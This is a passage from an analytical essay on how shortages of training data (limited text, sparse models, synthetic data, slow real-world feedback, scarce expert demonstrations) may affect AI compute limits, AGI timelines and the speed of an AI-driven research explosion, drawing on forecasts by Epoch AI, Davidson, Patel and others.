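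Epoch AI wrote that adding 400 trillion tokens to the 500 trillion available from text would allow training runs ten times larger than text alone. By its own conversion rule, runs that large would take about three times the data. The addition less than doubles the data, which would allow runs about three times larger. The high end of Epoch AI's range needs more generous assumptions. Its illustration starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, doubles the total by 2030, discards 80% of it as poor, and has developers train on the rest ten times. That comes to a little over 20 quadrillion tokens. It also counts all ten passes in full, while Villalobos and colleagues allowed at most a fivefold gain from repetition.

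Power is the tighter limit only if there is enough data for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. By the formula, such a run needs about 820 trillion tokens, which is well above the central estimate for text and near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. If that range is an 80% interval and roughly symmetric on a logarithmic scale, the chance that data falls short is about one in five. Ranking power ahead of data is therefore reasonable for the kind of model the study assumed, but it depends on images, video or repeated text being nearly as useful as fresh text. Epoch AI warned that images and video might do little for reasoning.

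To be conservative, the study left synthetic data out of these figures, but it did estimate how much compute generating such data would take. Suppose a developer uses a model with N parameters to write the training text for a new model with ten times the training compute. The new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters, so training it on one token takes 6 × 3.2N, or about 19N FLOP. The old model needs 2N FLOP to write one token. Epoch AI estimated that letting the old model reason step by step, using ten times the compute, would raise its writing to the standard of a model with ten times its training compute. Writing a token would then take 20N FLOP, about as much as training on it. Synthetic data would therefore double the compute needed, a delay of about six months if compute grows fourfold a year. Epoch AI acknowledged that the estimate is speculative, since nobody had yet shown this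 working at the scale of a frontier model's pre-training. If it does work, developers can use compute to produce more data, and data no longer caps training runs.

### Why sparse models reach the cap at a lower compute

Everything so far assumes a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. In a model with 1:32 sparsity, one parameter in 32 is active for any given token. Training compute depends only on the active parameters, but the inactive ones also need training data, so a sparse model needs more text for each active parameter. This raises r in the formula and reduces the largest training run that a given stock of text can support.

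In a note to its 2024 study, Epoch AI said that typical levels of sparsity would lower the data cap by a factor of at least ten if the text a model needs depends on all its parameters. The study ignored this effect because researchers did not understand scaling laws for sparse models well, and such models might need less text.

Vladimir Nesov used newer measurements in the online essay *Slowdown After 2028* (2025). According to a January 2025 paper, the best use of a given compute budget takes about three times as many tokens per active parameter at 1:8 sparsity as in a dense model, and about six times as many at 1:32. These increases are much smaller than the sparsity itself, so the effect is milder than in Epoch AI's note. But Nesov also started from a higher ratio for dense models, the roughly 40 tokens per parameter that Meta had found best for its largest Llama 3 model. Epoch AI had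 used 20. At 1:32 sparsity, Nesov's ratio rises to 240 tokens per active parameter, and the formula becomes C = 0.025 × D². The same text then supports a run only a twelfth as large as it would at Epoch AI's ratio for dense models.

Nesov applied this to companies' planned data centres. A run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP, which he expected to be possible in 2026, would need 400 trillion tokens at 1:32 sparsity, more than the roughly 240 trillion in all of Common Crawl before filtering. At 1:8 it would need 280 trillion, which a developer could just about reach by training six times on 46 trillion. A dataset of 46 trillion tokens is close in size to the largest disclosed training sets, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 or 2029 would need 1,400 trillion tokens. A developer might try 14 passes over 100 trillion, but Nesov doubted that this would work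 well and expected the compute to go to other uses, such as training on video.

The argument also weakens the case for ranking power ahead of data. At 240 tokens per active parameter, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 2,800 trillion tokens, close to the middle of Epoch AI's range on a logarithmic scale. On the same assumptions as before, the chance that data falls short is then nearly one in two.

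However, sparsity lowers the cap on compute more than it lowers the cap on what AI can do, because sparse models get better results from the same amount of arithmetic. If 1:32 sparsity made each operation as useful as six in a dense model, a sparse run with a sixth of the compute would match a dense run at the dense cap, and the stock of text would support the same effective compute either way. Developers would only reach the limit sooner. Forecasters can overestimate the cap by combining a figure calculated for dense models with a rate of software progress that already includes the gains from sparsity, because this counts the gains but not the extra data that sparse models need for the same compute.

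Nesov was mostly concerned with what happens later. He calculated that the compute in frontier training systems would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. After that, companies could not keep raising their budgets without a huge commercial success, so growth would fall to about 1.4 times a year, the rate at which chips get cheaper. Another 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050, and developers would have no new text to train on. He thought that if AI had not reached critical capabilities by around 2030, and if reinforcement learning only brings out what a model has already learned from text, the wait might last decades. In his forecast, the lack of new text makes the compute of the 2030s and 2040s less useful, which adds to the delay from slower compute growth.

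One reader objected that the essay was too optimistic about repetition. The experiments Nesov relied on used training sets of less than a trillion tokens. A set of 40 trillion may contain the same ideas many times in different words, so training on it five times might add little. Nesov replied that ordinary scaling laws already account for this redundancy, because they describe slow gains from exponentially more text, but he agreed that repetition makes the redundancy worse.

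### From a stock of text to a supply that compute creates

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that the largest training runs will reach about 10^29 FLOP by 2030 if trends continue, a thousand times the compute of the leading models in 2025. Epoch AI keeps its earlier estimate of human text, between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens, and says that developers could use all of it before 2030, but does not expect data as a whole to run out by then. A run of 10^29 FLOP needs about 580 trillion tokens by the dense formula and about 2,000 trillion by Nesov's, so the forecast depends on something besides human text.

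The report relies on two sources of data. The first is images, video and audio, which might expand the public stock tenfold or more. However, models were still worse at simple questions about pictures than at harder questions about text, and developers may not find it worthwhile to train on so much of this material. The second is synthetic data, which the 2024 study had excluded. In 2025, Epoch AI expected synthetic data to be important, and judged that either source would be enough if it proved practical and useful.

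Epoch AI's view of synthetic data had changed because developers had begun to train reasoning models, which practise on problems with checkable answers. For R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Epoch AI estimated that tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems led to trillions of tokens of generated data, or roughly a hundred thousand generated tokens for each human one. The rule that compute equals 0.3 times the square of the tokens does not apply to this stage, because most of the compute goes into producing attempts and checking them. If developers use a growing share of their compute this way, a cap calculated from human text limits a shrinking share of training. Epoch AI was unsure how far the benefits would extend, since a model mostly generates data that resembles what it has already learned, and important skills may lie outside that.

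The trends in the report also suggest that pre-training has been using up text faster than the square rule would predict. Training sets for language models grew 2.7 times a year, which at a constant ratio of tokens to parameters would go with compute growing more than seven times a year. Training compute grew only four to five times a year, so the ratio must have risen, by something like 60% a year. This figure is rough because the two trends cover different sets of models, but it fits with developers training smaller or sparser models on more text.

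*AI in 2030* forecasts which kinds of data will become more valuable, but gives no new data-based upper limit on compute. These kinds include hard problems whose solutions a computer can check, examples that improve a model's style and tone, and material on subjects with little public text, such as programming languages with little published code. A lack of such data is a shortage of quality or coverage, which a forecaster cannot represent by counting tokens.

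## Forecasts that lengthen timelines because data is scarce

Several forecasters have argued that shortages of high-quality data, and gaps in what the data covers, should push forecast dates back regardless of how many tokens the web holds. They point out that skilled people have never written down much of what they know, and that some skills take years of real-world practice, which faster chips can't shorten. These are good reasons to expect delay, but hardly anyone who gives them has estimated how many years data limits alone should add to a forecast, or how much probability they should shift to later dates.

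### A supply of data that could shrink

In a 2023 review, Kannegieter gave five arguments for longer timelines than Davidson's, and he put dataset quality first. He objected that Davidson's equation for effective compute includes neither the quality of data nor developers' continued access to it. He thought developers could even lose data they already relied on.

Kannegieter described the spread of AI-written text as possibly the most serious threat. As it fills the web, developers who collect new training data pick up the errors of earlier models along with human writing. He cited experiments in which models trained on the output of earlier models lost the rarer parts of the original data, and he compared the process to repeatedly photographing a photograph. Paying people for fresh data may not help, because by one estimate he cited, 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace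 for small online jobs, were using language models to do the work.

The other threats are legal and commercial. Kannegieter argued that technology companies can absorb large fines for copyright infringement, but that a court order to stop using a dataset, or the models trained on it, would hurt them far more. He called any estimate of the lawsuits' chances very speculative. *The New York Times* had already begun to withdraw its articles from some datasets. Professions could also bargain to keep their work out of training data. He thought such restrictions fairly unlikely in most fields but more likely in health care, which makes up 18% of the US economy.

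Kannegieter wrote that these threats could set timelines back by "years", but he didn't run any of them through Davidson's model. The review does report a five-year delay from that model, but it comes from changing an assumption about duplicated research, so it doesn't measure the effect of data. Davidson's model assumes that researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work, so it raises research effort to a power below one, by default 0.7. Doubling the effort then yields about 1.6 times as much progress. Kannegieter preferred a power near 0.1, at which doubling yields only 1.07 times as much. With Davidson's best-guess settings for everything else, this change moved full automation from 2040 to 2045. One commenter who tried other settings got a delay of two or three years.

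Different data problems would delay different milestones, so it would be hard to give a single figure for how much they would lengthen timelines. If hospitals refused to share patient records, only the last part of Davidson's takeoff would take longer, whereas polluted web text would slow progress on nearly everything.

Davidson agreed about the direction of the effect, but replied that synthetic data might eventually be better than random internet text. Kannegieter answered that each synthetic example would have to be true to the real world, and that the whole collection would have to keep the spread of the original data, including its rare cases.

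Developers have since met the accuracy condition in some subjects. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that in mathematics and coding, an AI can generate many problems and keep only those whose solutions pass a check. This does less for the variety of examples, because a checker can reject wrong answers but can't add kinds of problem that the model doesn't generate. Pollution of the web also looks more manageable than it did in 2023. Microsoft AI still found 30 trillion tokens of human text for its 2026 model after trying to filter out AI writing, so the main effect so far may be that collecting text takes more work.

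Another reader of the review thought developers already had more data than their algorithms could use, and expected new designs to learn from far less. Kannegieter agreed that such a breakthrough would remove the problem, but thought it would take one or two major discoveries. He also said that good data was scarce in robotics and specialised knowledge in any case. Davidson has since moved somewhat closer to Kannegieter's view. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, he expects data bottlenecks to slow an intelligence explosion, though not to prevent one.

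Kannegieter presented his five arguments as independent, but his arguments about common sense and data overlap. He claimed that current models generalise badly to new situations, partly because nobody has recorded the relevant expertise and partly because some practice is too dangerous. For example, a robot can't learn to teach children to swim by letting them drown. A forecaster who added a separate delay for each argument would count part of the data shortage twice.

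The evidence for poor generalisation is also dated. In 2023 Kannegieter cited a best AI score of 31% on ARC, a set of visual puzzles on which people average 84%. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version of ARC. This weakens the claim that models can't work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples, but it is only weak evidence that they can learn expertise nobody has written down.

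### Skills that take years of feedback

A more serious obstacle would remain even if every archive stayed open. For many jobs, the useful data comes from doing the job and seeing what happens, which can happen only as fast as real events allow. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, included this obstacle in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), their entry in an Open Philanthropy forecasting contest. To estimate the chance that AI will do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less by 2043, they split this outcome into ten steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps succeed.

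| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No delay that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% |

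The product is 0.4%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their 40% estimate on how people learn. A person tries something, sees the result and adjusts the next attempt, and learning a complex job this way takes 20 to 30 years. An AI chef that bakes a hundred soufflés one at a time, improving the recipe after each, can't finish sooner than a human chef, however fast its chips are. Developers could copy the trained chef, but they would have to wait for the first one to finish learning. If AI learned only at this speed, they reasoned, developers might have the algorithms and hardware by 2043 and still wait until 2073 for AI chemists and lawyers.

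They contrasted chess with driving. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, played 44 million games in nine hours, about 1,400 a second, because a computer can both play a game and score it. Waymo had worked on self-driving cars for 14 years and spent heavily on collecting data from real roads, but its cars still fell short of human drivers.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggested that developers could avoid the wait by building realistic simulations of jobs, recording enormous numbers of people at work, or letting many AI systems practise at once and pool what they learn. But they doubted that anyone could do this quickly for the huge variety of jobs in an economy, many of which have no clear definition of success, and said their 40% estimate might be too high.

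The 40% is only partly a discount for scarce data. Simulations and recordings are data in the ordinary sense, and a developer with enough money could buy more of them. The soufflé problem is about time, because each attempt depends on the result of the last. An AI that learned exactly as efficiently as a person would still take as many years, so better sample efficiency alone would solve the problem only if AI learned from far fewer attempts than people need. A forecaster who used the whole factor as a penalty for scarce data would therefore include a delay that no amount of existing data could remove.

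The time argument is strongest for work such as cooking and nursing, where somebody has to wait for the physical world or for other people. It is weaker for computer work, because a program can test its own code in seconds and a language model has already been trained on most of what a law student would spend years reading. Since 2023, developers have trained reasoning models on huge numbers of automatically scored problems in parallel, which is close to the simulation route that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described. This has worked best in mathematics and coding, where simulation is easiest. The 40% estimate now looks low for those fields, but it is much easier to defend for the whole economy.

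### Whether the ten probabilities can be multiplied

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is valid even if the steps aren't independent, as long as each figure is conditional on the earlier successes, because P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised this point and wrote that they had adjusted for it. For example, they assumed that a world close to their milestone would build chip factories faster than today's and face greater risks of war and regulation. None of the adjustments they listed concerns learning.

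The learning step seems to need adjustment most, because it overlaps heavily with the algorithms step. For the algorithms step, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require a method that works without giant datasets for each task and without accurate simulations. Developers with such a method would already have solved a good part of the learning problem, so the learning step should be more likely to succeed than it would be otherwise. Raising its probability from 40% to 80% doubles the final estimate to 0.8%.

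Fast-learning AI might also help with the later steps. Suppose the learning step stayed at 40%, but fast learning raised the chance of cheap robots to 90%, of enough chips and power to 80%, and of low running costs to 40%. The product would then be about 2.6%, more than six times the published figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had reason to doubt some of these increases, because they expected the physics of semiconductors to limit how much AI could speed up hardware progress. Still, the result depends heavily on how well a forecaster estimates the effect of success at one step on the chances of the others.

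Without the learning step, their estimate would still be only 1%, because most of the pessimism comes from the 16% they assign to running costs and from the large number of steps. The paper is a useful attempt to quantify slow learning, but it is weak evidence that data scarcity makes transformative AI unlikely by 2043.

### Expert examples for every skill

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, based his timelines on how companies improve their models. In a June 2025 thread quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he called them "slightly longer" than those of many of his guests. He thought the main obstacle was that models couldn't learn on the job as people do. He gave even odds that AI could do taxes from start to finish by the end of 2028.

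Patel's argument about data starts from the fact that reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so a model must sometimes succeed before it can improve. If it solves a task once in a thousand tries, a computer can run the thousand tries and train it on the success. If it would succeed only once in a trillion, it will in practice never produce a success to learn from, and a person has to show it how. Patel therefore expected developers to need, as Transformer quotes him, "mind-stretching amounts of human expert trajectories in every single field and skill". These trajectories are step-by-step records of someone doing a task.

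Some work is even harder to train AI on because its results arrive months or years later. Nobody can rerun the same year of a business a thousand times to find out which decision caused the result. Patel concluded that AI would need to learn such work from small amounts of messy experience, as people do, because no larger body of data exists.

Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds RL environments for AI developers, described the same scarcity to Transformer. His company trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions, which takes experts in attacking AI systems, and he said there were only so many top ones to hire. He has a commercial interest in environments being hard to make, but he also sees the shortage directly. One AI researcher was struck by how much companies were paying doctors and PhDs to write example answers, and said this had moved him slightly towards longer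 timelines, though he didn't say by how much.

Patel has since shortened his timeline. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published in November, he wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it plausible as early as 2027.

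He gave two main reasons. AI had improved extremely fast in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, and he thought AI research offered similar checks. METR had also concluded, after three months inside Anthropic, that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and that its use of AI probably explained most of the increase. Many other forecasters reconsidered their timelines after METR's report, according to *Quickly, There's No Time*.

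Patel has not withdrawn his claim about expert examples. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says that GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't do his video editor's job. He has, however, changed his mind about how AI will gain broad ability. He now expects AI that is good at the narrow job of AI research to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and broad ability to follow.

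Cindy Wu objected that defining good measures of progress takes data and environments, and that this is most of the work. Patel replied that AI research already has general measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how quickly it masters a new video game. He agreed that data is a big part of AI progress, but said public pre-training datasets had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data, improvements that machine-learning researchers can make without being experts in anything else.

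This answers part of the objection. Patel's earlier argument was about the demonstrations that companies buy privately from doctors, lawyers and programmers, which public pre-training datasets don't contain. If those purchases account for much of the recent progress in specialised work, AI researchers can't replace them with better filters. Patel's new date therefore depends on AI discovering a way to learn from far fewer such examples. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that AI can find one quickly, because research takes many skills that nobody has recorded.

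### Turning the worry into a discount

Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 very rarely estimate the effect of data separately. Lifland's adjustment from late 2030 to mid-2032 comes closest, but it also covers unknown mistakes in the model. Ege Erdil, who worked on GATE, has a median of 2040 for full automation. He gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives more than 50%. Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) doesn't attribute any of the gap between them to data. Transformer reports that people on the slower side of the debate expect the necessary breakthroughs to take perhaps five years, perhaps 20 or longer, a range too wide to use as an adjustment.

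A forecaster who wants to be explicit can use a discount that changes over time:

P(t) = P₀(t) × (1 − s(t))

P₀(t) is the probability of reaching the milestone by year t if there is enough data, and s(t) is the probability that a shortage is still blocking it in that year. The formula assumes that the shortage is independent of the other obstacles. Leaving data out is equivalent to setting s(t) to zero in every year. Cotra reserves some probability for the case in which no amount of compute is enough, and this works like a constant s(t) because it does not fall over time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave fast learning a probability of 40%, which implies an s(t) of 60% in 2043. That figure should fall towards zero by the 2070s, when AI could have learned at human speed.

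How far a discount for scarce data delays the median depends on whether the discount fades and how steeply the forecast rises. Suppose a forecaster who ignores data gives a milestone a 50% chance by 2035 and 62.5% by 2040. A constant discount of 20% lowers these to 40% and 50%, which moves the median five years, to 2040. If the forecaster expects developers to ease the shortage, so that the discount falls to 10% by 2040, the probability for 2040 is about 56% and the median moves only to about 2038. In a forecast that rises more steeply, from 50% in 2030 to 62.5% in 2031, a constant discount of 20% delays the median by only one year. Forecasters who agree about data can therefore move their dates by very different amounts.

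The discount should also cover only difficulty that the forecast doesn't already include. A trend in task length, for example, already reflects the difficulty developers have had getting data, so a forecaster who extends it and then subtracts the full effect of scarce data counts part of that effect twice. The discount should instead depend on how much harder new examples will be to get than earlier ones were. They may be only slightly harder to get for coding, but could be much harder for work that depends on unrecorded skill or slow feedback.

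## Whether data limits would slow AI research done by AI

How much a forecast should discount for scarce data depends on how quickly developers can ease the shortage. That is harder to judge once AI does most of the research, because AI would then also produce much of the training data. Davidson's 2026 essay for Forethought considers this case and divides future progress into three phases. In the scaling phase, companies carry on much as they do now until AI matches people at AI research. A software intelligence explosion then takes place inside data centres. In the deployment phase, AI learns thousands of specific jobs across the economy. Davidson thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the end of the scaling phase. He would be surprised if it made the explosion take more than twice as long, and he expects it to matter little in competitive industries during deployment.

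### Reaching AI that can do the research

Davidson starts the explosion at what he calls AI-human parity. This is the point at which an AI company's AI systems alone could make a year's worth of progress (at the pace of 2020 to 2025) as quickly as its human researchers alone, if the researchers used no AI developed after 2020. The two together would achieve far more than either alone, because people could leave the execution to AI and focus on planning. He guesses that the company would then have about ten times as much cognitive labour as it would without AI. If cognitive labour and compute each account for half of research progress, software progress would speed up by a factor of 10^0.5, or about three.

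He did not study the period before parity closely, but he finds it plausible that data limits would cause delays then. Limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce what developers gain from larger pre-training runs. Code is plentiful, but few records show research taste, meaning good judgement about which experiments to run. If practice in RL environments improves only the skills practised, which researchers still dispute, companies would have to create data for most parts of the research process. They could record researchers' screens or build an environment for each kind of task.

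Tom Reed expects longer delays. He told Transformer that AI research also takes skill in coordinating dozens of parallel projects, running computing clusters the size of small cities and producing the chips inside them. People carry much of this knowledge in their heads, and some of it depends on studies nobody has done, so an AI that learned from fewer examples would still have nothing to learn from. Even if every employee at the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera, narrated the work and answered the AI's questions, Reed suspects that developers would need months of recordings before they could start. The first attempt would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take more time. He thinks such obstacles could lengthen takeoff by several years.

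The TSMC example is weaker evidence about a software explosion than about later phases, since a software explosion by definition needs no new chips. The skills it does need belong mostly to people AI companies already employ, so the companies can record those skills without anyone else's permission. Some evidence also suggests that models are acquiring research judgement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Anthropic of its researchers and its models on AI research decisions. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Anthropic was judging its own product, and making a good choice at one decision point takes much less skill than directing a project, but the result counts against the idea that models need a vast new dataset to acquire research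 judgement.

### The number that decides whether progress accelerates

Two effects work against each other when AI improves AI software. Better AI does more research, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A standard model from economics, leaving out a constant, is

growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If better software lets the same chips do proportionally more research, R rises in step with A, and A's growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), which increases over time when λ is greater than β.

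Forecasters therefore focus on the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is above 1, progress accelerates without added hardware, and if r is below 1, progress slows. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, r is 2 and each doubling of efficiency takes about 70% as long as the one before. Over a long period of steady growth, r also equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so researchers can estimate it from past data.

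Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that the feedback from AI doing AI research could overcome diminishing returns. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used an AI company as a proxy and estimated yearly growth rates of about 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for labour. With a weight of two thirds on compute, research effort grew at about 1.15, so r, the ratio of efficiency growth to effort growth, is a little below 1. During a software explosion, however, compute hardly grows and only labour, with its one-third weight, can increase, which lowers the effective return to about 0.3. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* also warns that a calculation based on cognitive labour alone overstates the case for an explosion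 if experiments matter.

Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that research depends on the number of experiments a company can run, and more efficient algorithms let it run more on the same chips. He still put the chance of an explosion that raised effective compute by five orders of magnitude within a year at 10% to 40%. Any delay from data limits would add to obstacles that might prevent the explosion anyway.

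### How data could slow the explosion

Davidson does not expect data quantity to hold back the explosion. Forecasts of an explosion extrapolate improvements in efficiency, and a company can reuse the same data in every experiment. The company also could not train on far more data each year, because its compute would stay roughly constant. He acknowledges that some algorithmic advances work better in larger training runs, which use more compute and more data. If progress would be half as fast at a fixed scale, r would also halve, which could block the explosion. He classes this as a compute bottleneck. A forecaster who accounts for compute and data separately has to include this effect under one or the other.

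Davidson expects data quality to cause a real slowdown. Companies have improved their data mostly by drawing on what people already know or have made. They filter out poor text, pay experts for demonstrations and build environments in which a model has to reproduce complex software that people wrote. He calls the best data they can easily get this way the human-quality ceiling. To train a model that surpasses the best human experts, AI would have to construct better examples than any that exist, for instance by using a lot of compute to think through each demonstration.

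Davidson doesn't think progress would stop at the ceiling, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Human experts already build environments for tasks they can't do themselves, and a model that succeeds at such a task produces data above the ceiling. He also points out that in many areas data has been close to the ceiling for some time. If software progress in those areas has not slowed, which he thinks plausible, the effect is probably small.

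The slowdown from data coverage, which he calls the paradigm tax, comes from the lack of human writing about techniques that AI itself invents. Today's language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. An AI that had matched people at working with the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's models, might therefore fall behind them at working with a replacement it had invented.

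AI could write up each invention and add the write-up to the next model's training data. Davidson thinks this would help only a little, because a model that learns slowly needs to see the idea in thousands of varied contexts. AI could generate those too, but that would take compute. Models trained purely on synthetic data also often do worse than models trained on a mix that includes some human data. A company could avoid these problems by ignoring promising techniques, but that would also slow progress. The slowdown would end once AI learned new ideas about as efficiently as people do, which Davidson expects late in the intelligence explosion. After that, AI might have the advantage, since thousands of copies could practise a new technique at once, while a human researcher would need years.

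One reader of the essay questioned whether the explosion could start before AI can learn quickly from few examples, since researchers need that ability to keep their taste current as the frontier moves. Davidson's answer to a similar objection is that people would keep doing the parts of research where data is scarce, and that AI working alone would rely on constant checking and long deliberation. If the reader is right, the data shortage would delay the start of the explosion rather than slow it once it was under way.

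### Constant delays and growing delays

Davidson's conclusion that progress would still accelerate depends on a bottleneck slowing every step by about the same factor. In his example, AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it and one more month to reach superintelligence. A bottleneck might stretch these steps to 6 months and 1.5 months, but the second would still be four times faster than the first.

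A longer example shows how much the result depends on the delay staying constant. Suppose each step is an equal gain in AI research ability, the first takes 12 months, and every later step takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The total time never exceeds 12/(1 − 0.7) = 40 months, however many steps there are. The table compares this case with three kinds of delay.

| Step | No shortage (months) | Constant 50% delay | Delay factor starts at 1.2 and grows by a fifth each step | Delay factor starts at 1.5 and grows by half each step |
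|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 14.4 | 18.0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 12.1 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 10.2 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 20.8 |
| Total of all steps | 40 | 60 | 90 | No limit |

With a constant 50% delay, progress accelerates as before and the total rises to 60 months. If the delay factor instead grows by half at each step, every step takes 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times as long as the last, so progress slows down. In the growth equation, a constant delay changes only the constant, while a growing delay raises β. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, a delay that grows by half with each doubling of efficiency lowers r from 2 to about 0.9.

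The example also shows that a data shortage can be serious without stopping the acceleration. If the delay factor grows by a fifth at each step, every step is still shorter than the last, but the total time more than doubles. Davidson's twofold limit therefore holds only if the delay hardly grows, which is a stronger condition than his claim that progress would still accelerate requires. Even a twofold slowdown could make an explosion much less remarkable. In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden thought it about 60% likely that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one. If an explosion that just reached that mark were slowed twofold, it would take two years to deliver three years of progress, or 1.5 times the recent pace.

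Davidson expects a constant delay because every step above the human-quality ceiling lacks the same input, the stock of human expertise. He also considers that data may have been getting steadily harder to improve as it approached the ceiling. Past trends would then already include the growing difficulty, which would end at the ceiling, and r would be higher afterwards. He favors the one-time slowdown explanation because he sees extracting expertise and constructing data as different kinds of work.

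Neither version shows how quickly constructed data gets harder to improve as AI moves further above the ceiling. Researchers estimated r from years in which companies could still draw on human expertise, so their estimates provide little evidence about this. The difficulty may grow slowly in mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. In areas such as research taste, examples better than any person's work may get steadily harder to judge.

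The paradigm tax probably grows for a while and then levels off. The first new technique would make only a little of the human writing out of date, but by the tenth, most of it might be irrelevant, leaving little more to lose. If the delay factor in the example grew by half at each of the first three steps and then stayed constant, those steps would take 18 to 20 months each. Progress would then accelerate as Davidson expects, but the total would be about 103 months instead of 40.

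Reed's argument about slow iteration suggests a different kind of delay. As AI improves, thinking harder about a demonstration takes less time, but waiting for the result of a real event does not. Suppose every step needs three months of new real-world data, however capable the AI is. The first four steps then take 15.0, 11.4, 8.9 and 7.1 months. Because no step can take less than three months, progress speeds up at first and then levels off at no more than four steps a year. Ten steps would take 69 months, compared with 39 without the wait.

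AI companies can directly observe their models doing AI research, so they can see what goes wrong and write new training material the same day. Most AI experiments run on computers and finish in hours or weeks. These are good reasons to expect shorter waits for data in AI research than in almost any other field, so the case for assuming a fixed wait is much stronger after the intelligence explosion than during it.

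### Feedback models that include data

Cunningham and colleagues built a series of models of AI research, and several of them include data as an input. They connect the inputs by elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. In their central feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates without outside help when

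return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithms > 1

The analysis sets r, the return to research, to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, and estimates the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5. Research effort must therefore rise by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each additional point on the index.

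Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers had reported that its models made them four times as productive, after a gain of 16 points since early 2025, and ln(4)/16 is 0.087. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would make the true gain per point lower. But they also expect the gain per point to keep rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

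A data shortage would weaken this loop by making AI capability respond less to better algorithms. The calculation can't include that effect because companies publish almost nothing about their spending on data. Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of measured efficiency growth came from better data, and that data then stopped improving. The return to research would fall from 1 to 0.75, and the threshold would rise from about 15% to about 20%.

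In a fuller model, data can also speed up progress. More capable AI earns more revenue, its developer spends some of that revenue on new data, and the data makes the next AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues left this loop out of their calculation partly because they expect it to work more slowly than improvements in algorithms, but a version of it already exists at the level of a single AI company.

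In a note METR (2026) published in July, two of the paper's nine authors listed data among several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out. They did not find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their view is less confident than Davidson's conclusion that data won't stop the explosion, but the two are compatible.

### From AI research to other jobs

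AI research could accelerate without the rest of the economy doing so. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which produces economic value. Broad capability accelerates only if better algorithms keep improving it at a steady rate. For example, the feedback in AI research might have a strength of 1.2, above the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration. If each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency also makes broad capability 0.3% less responsive to further gains, the total for broad capability falls to 0.9, and only algorithms accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that missing data on practical work could cause this, and they think narrow capability is more likely to accelerate alone in the near term than together with broad capability.

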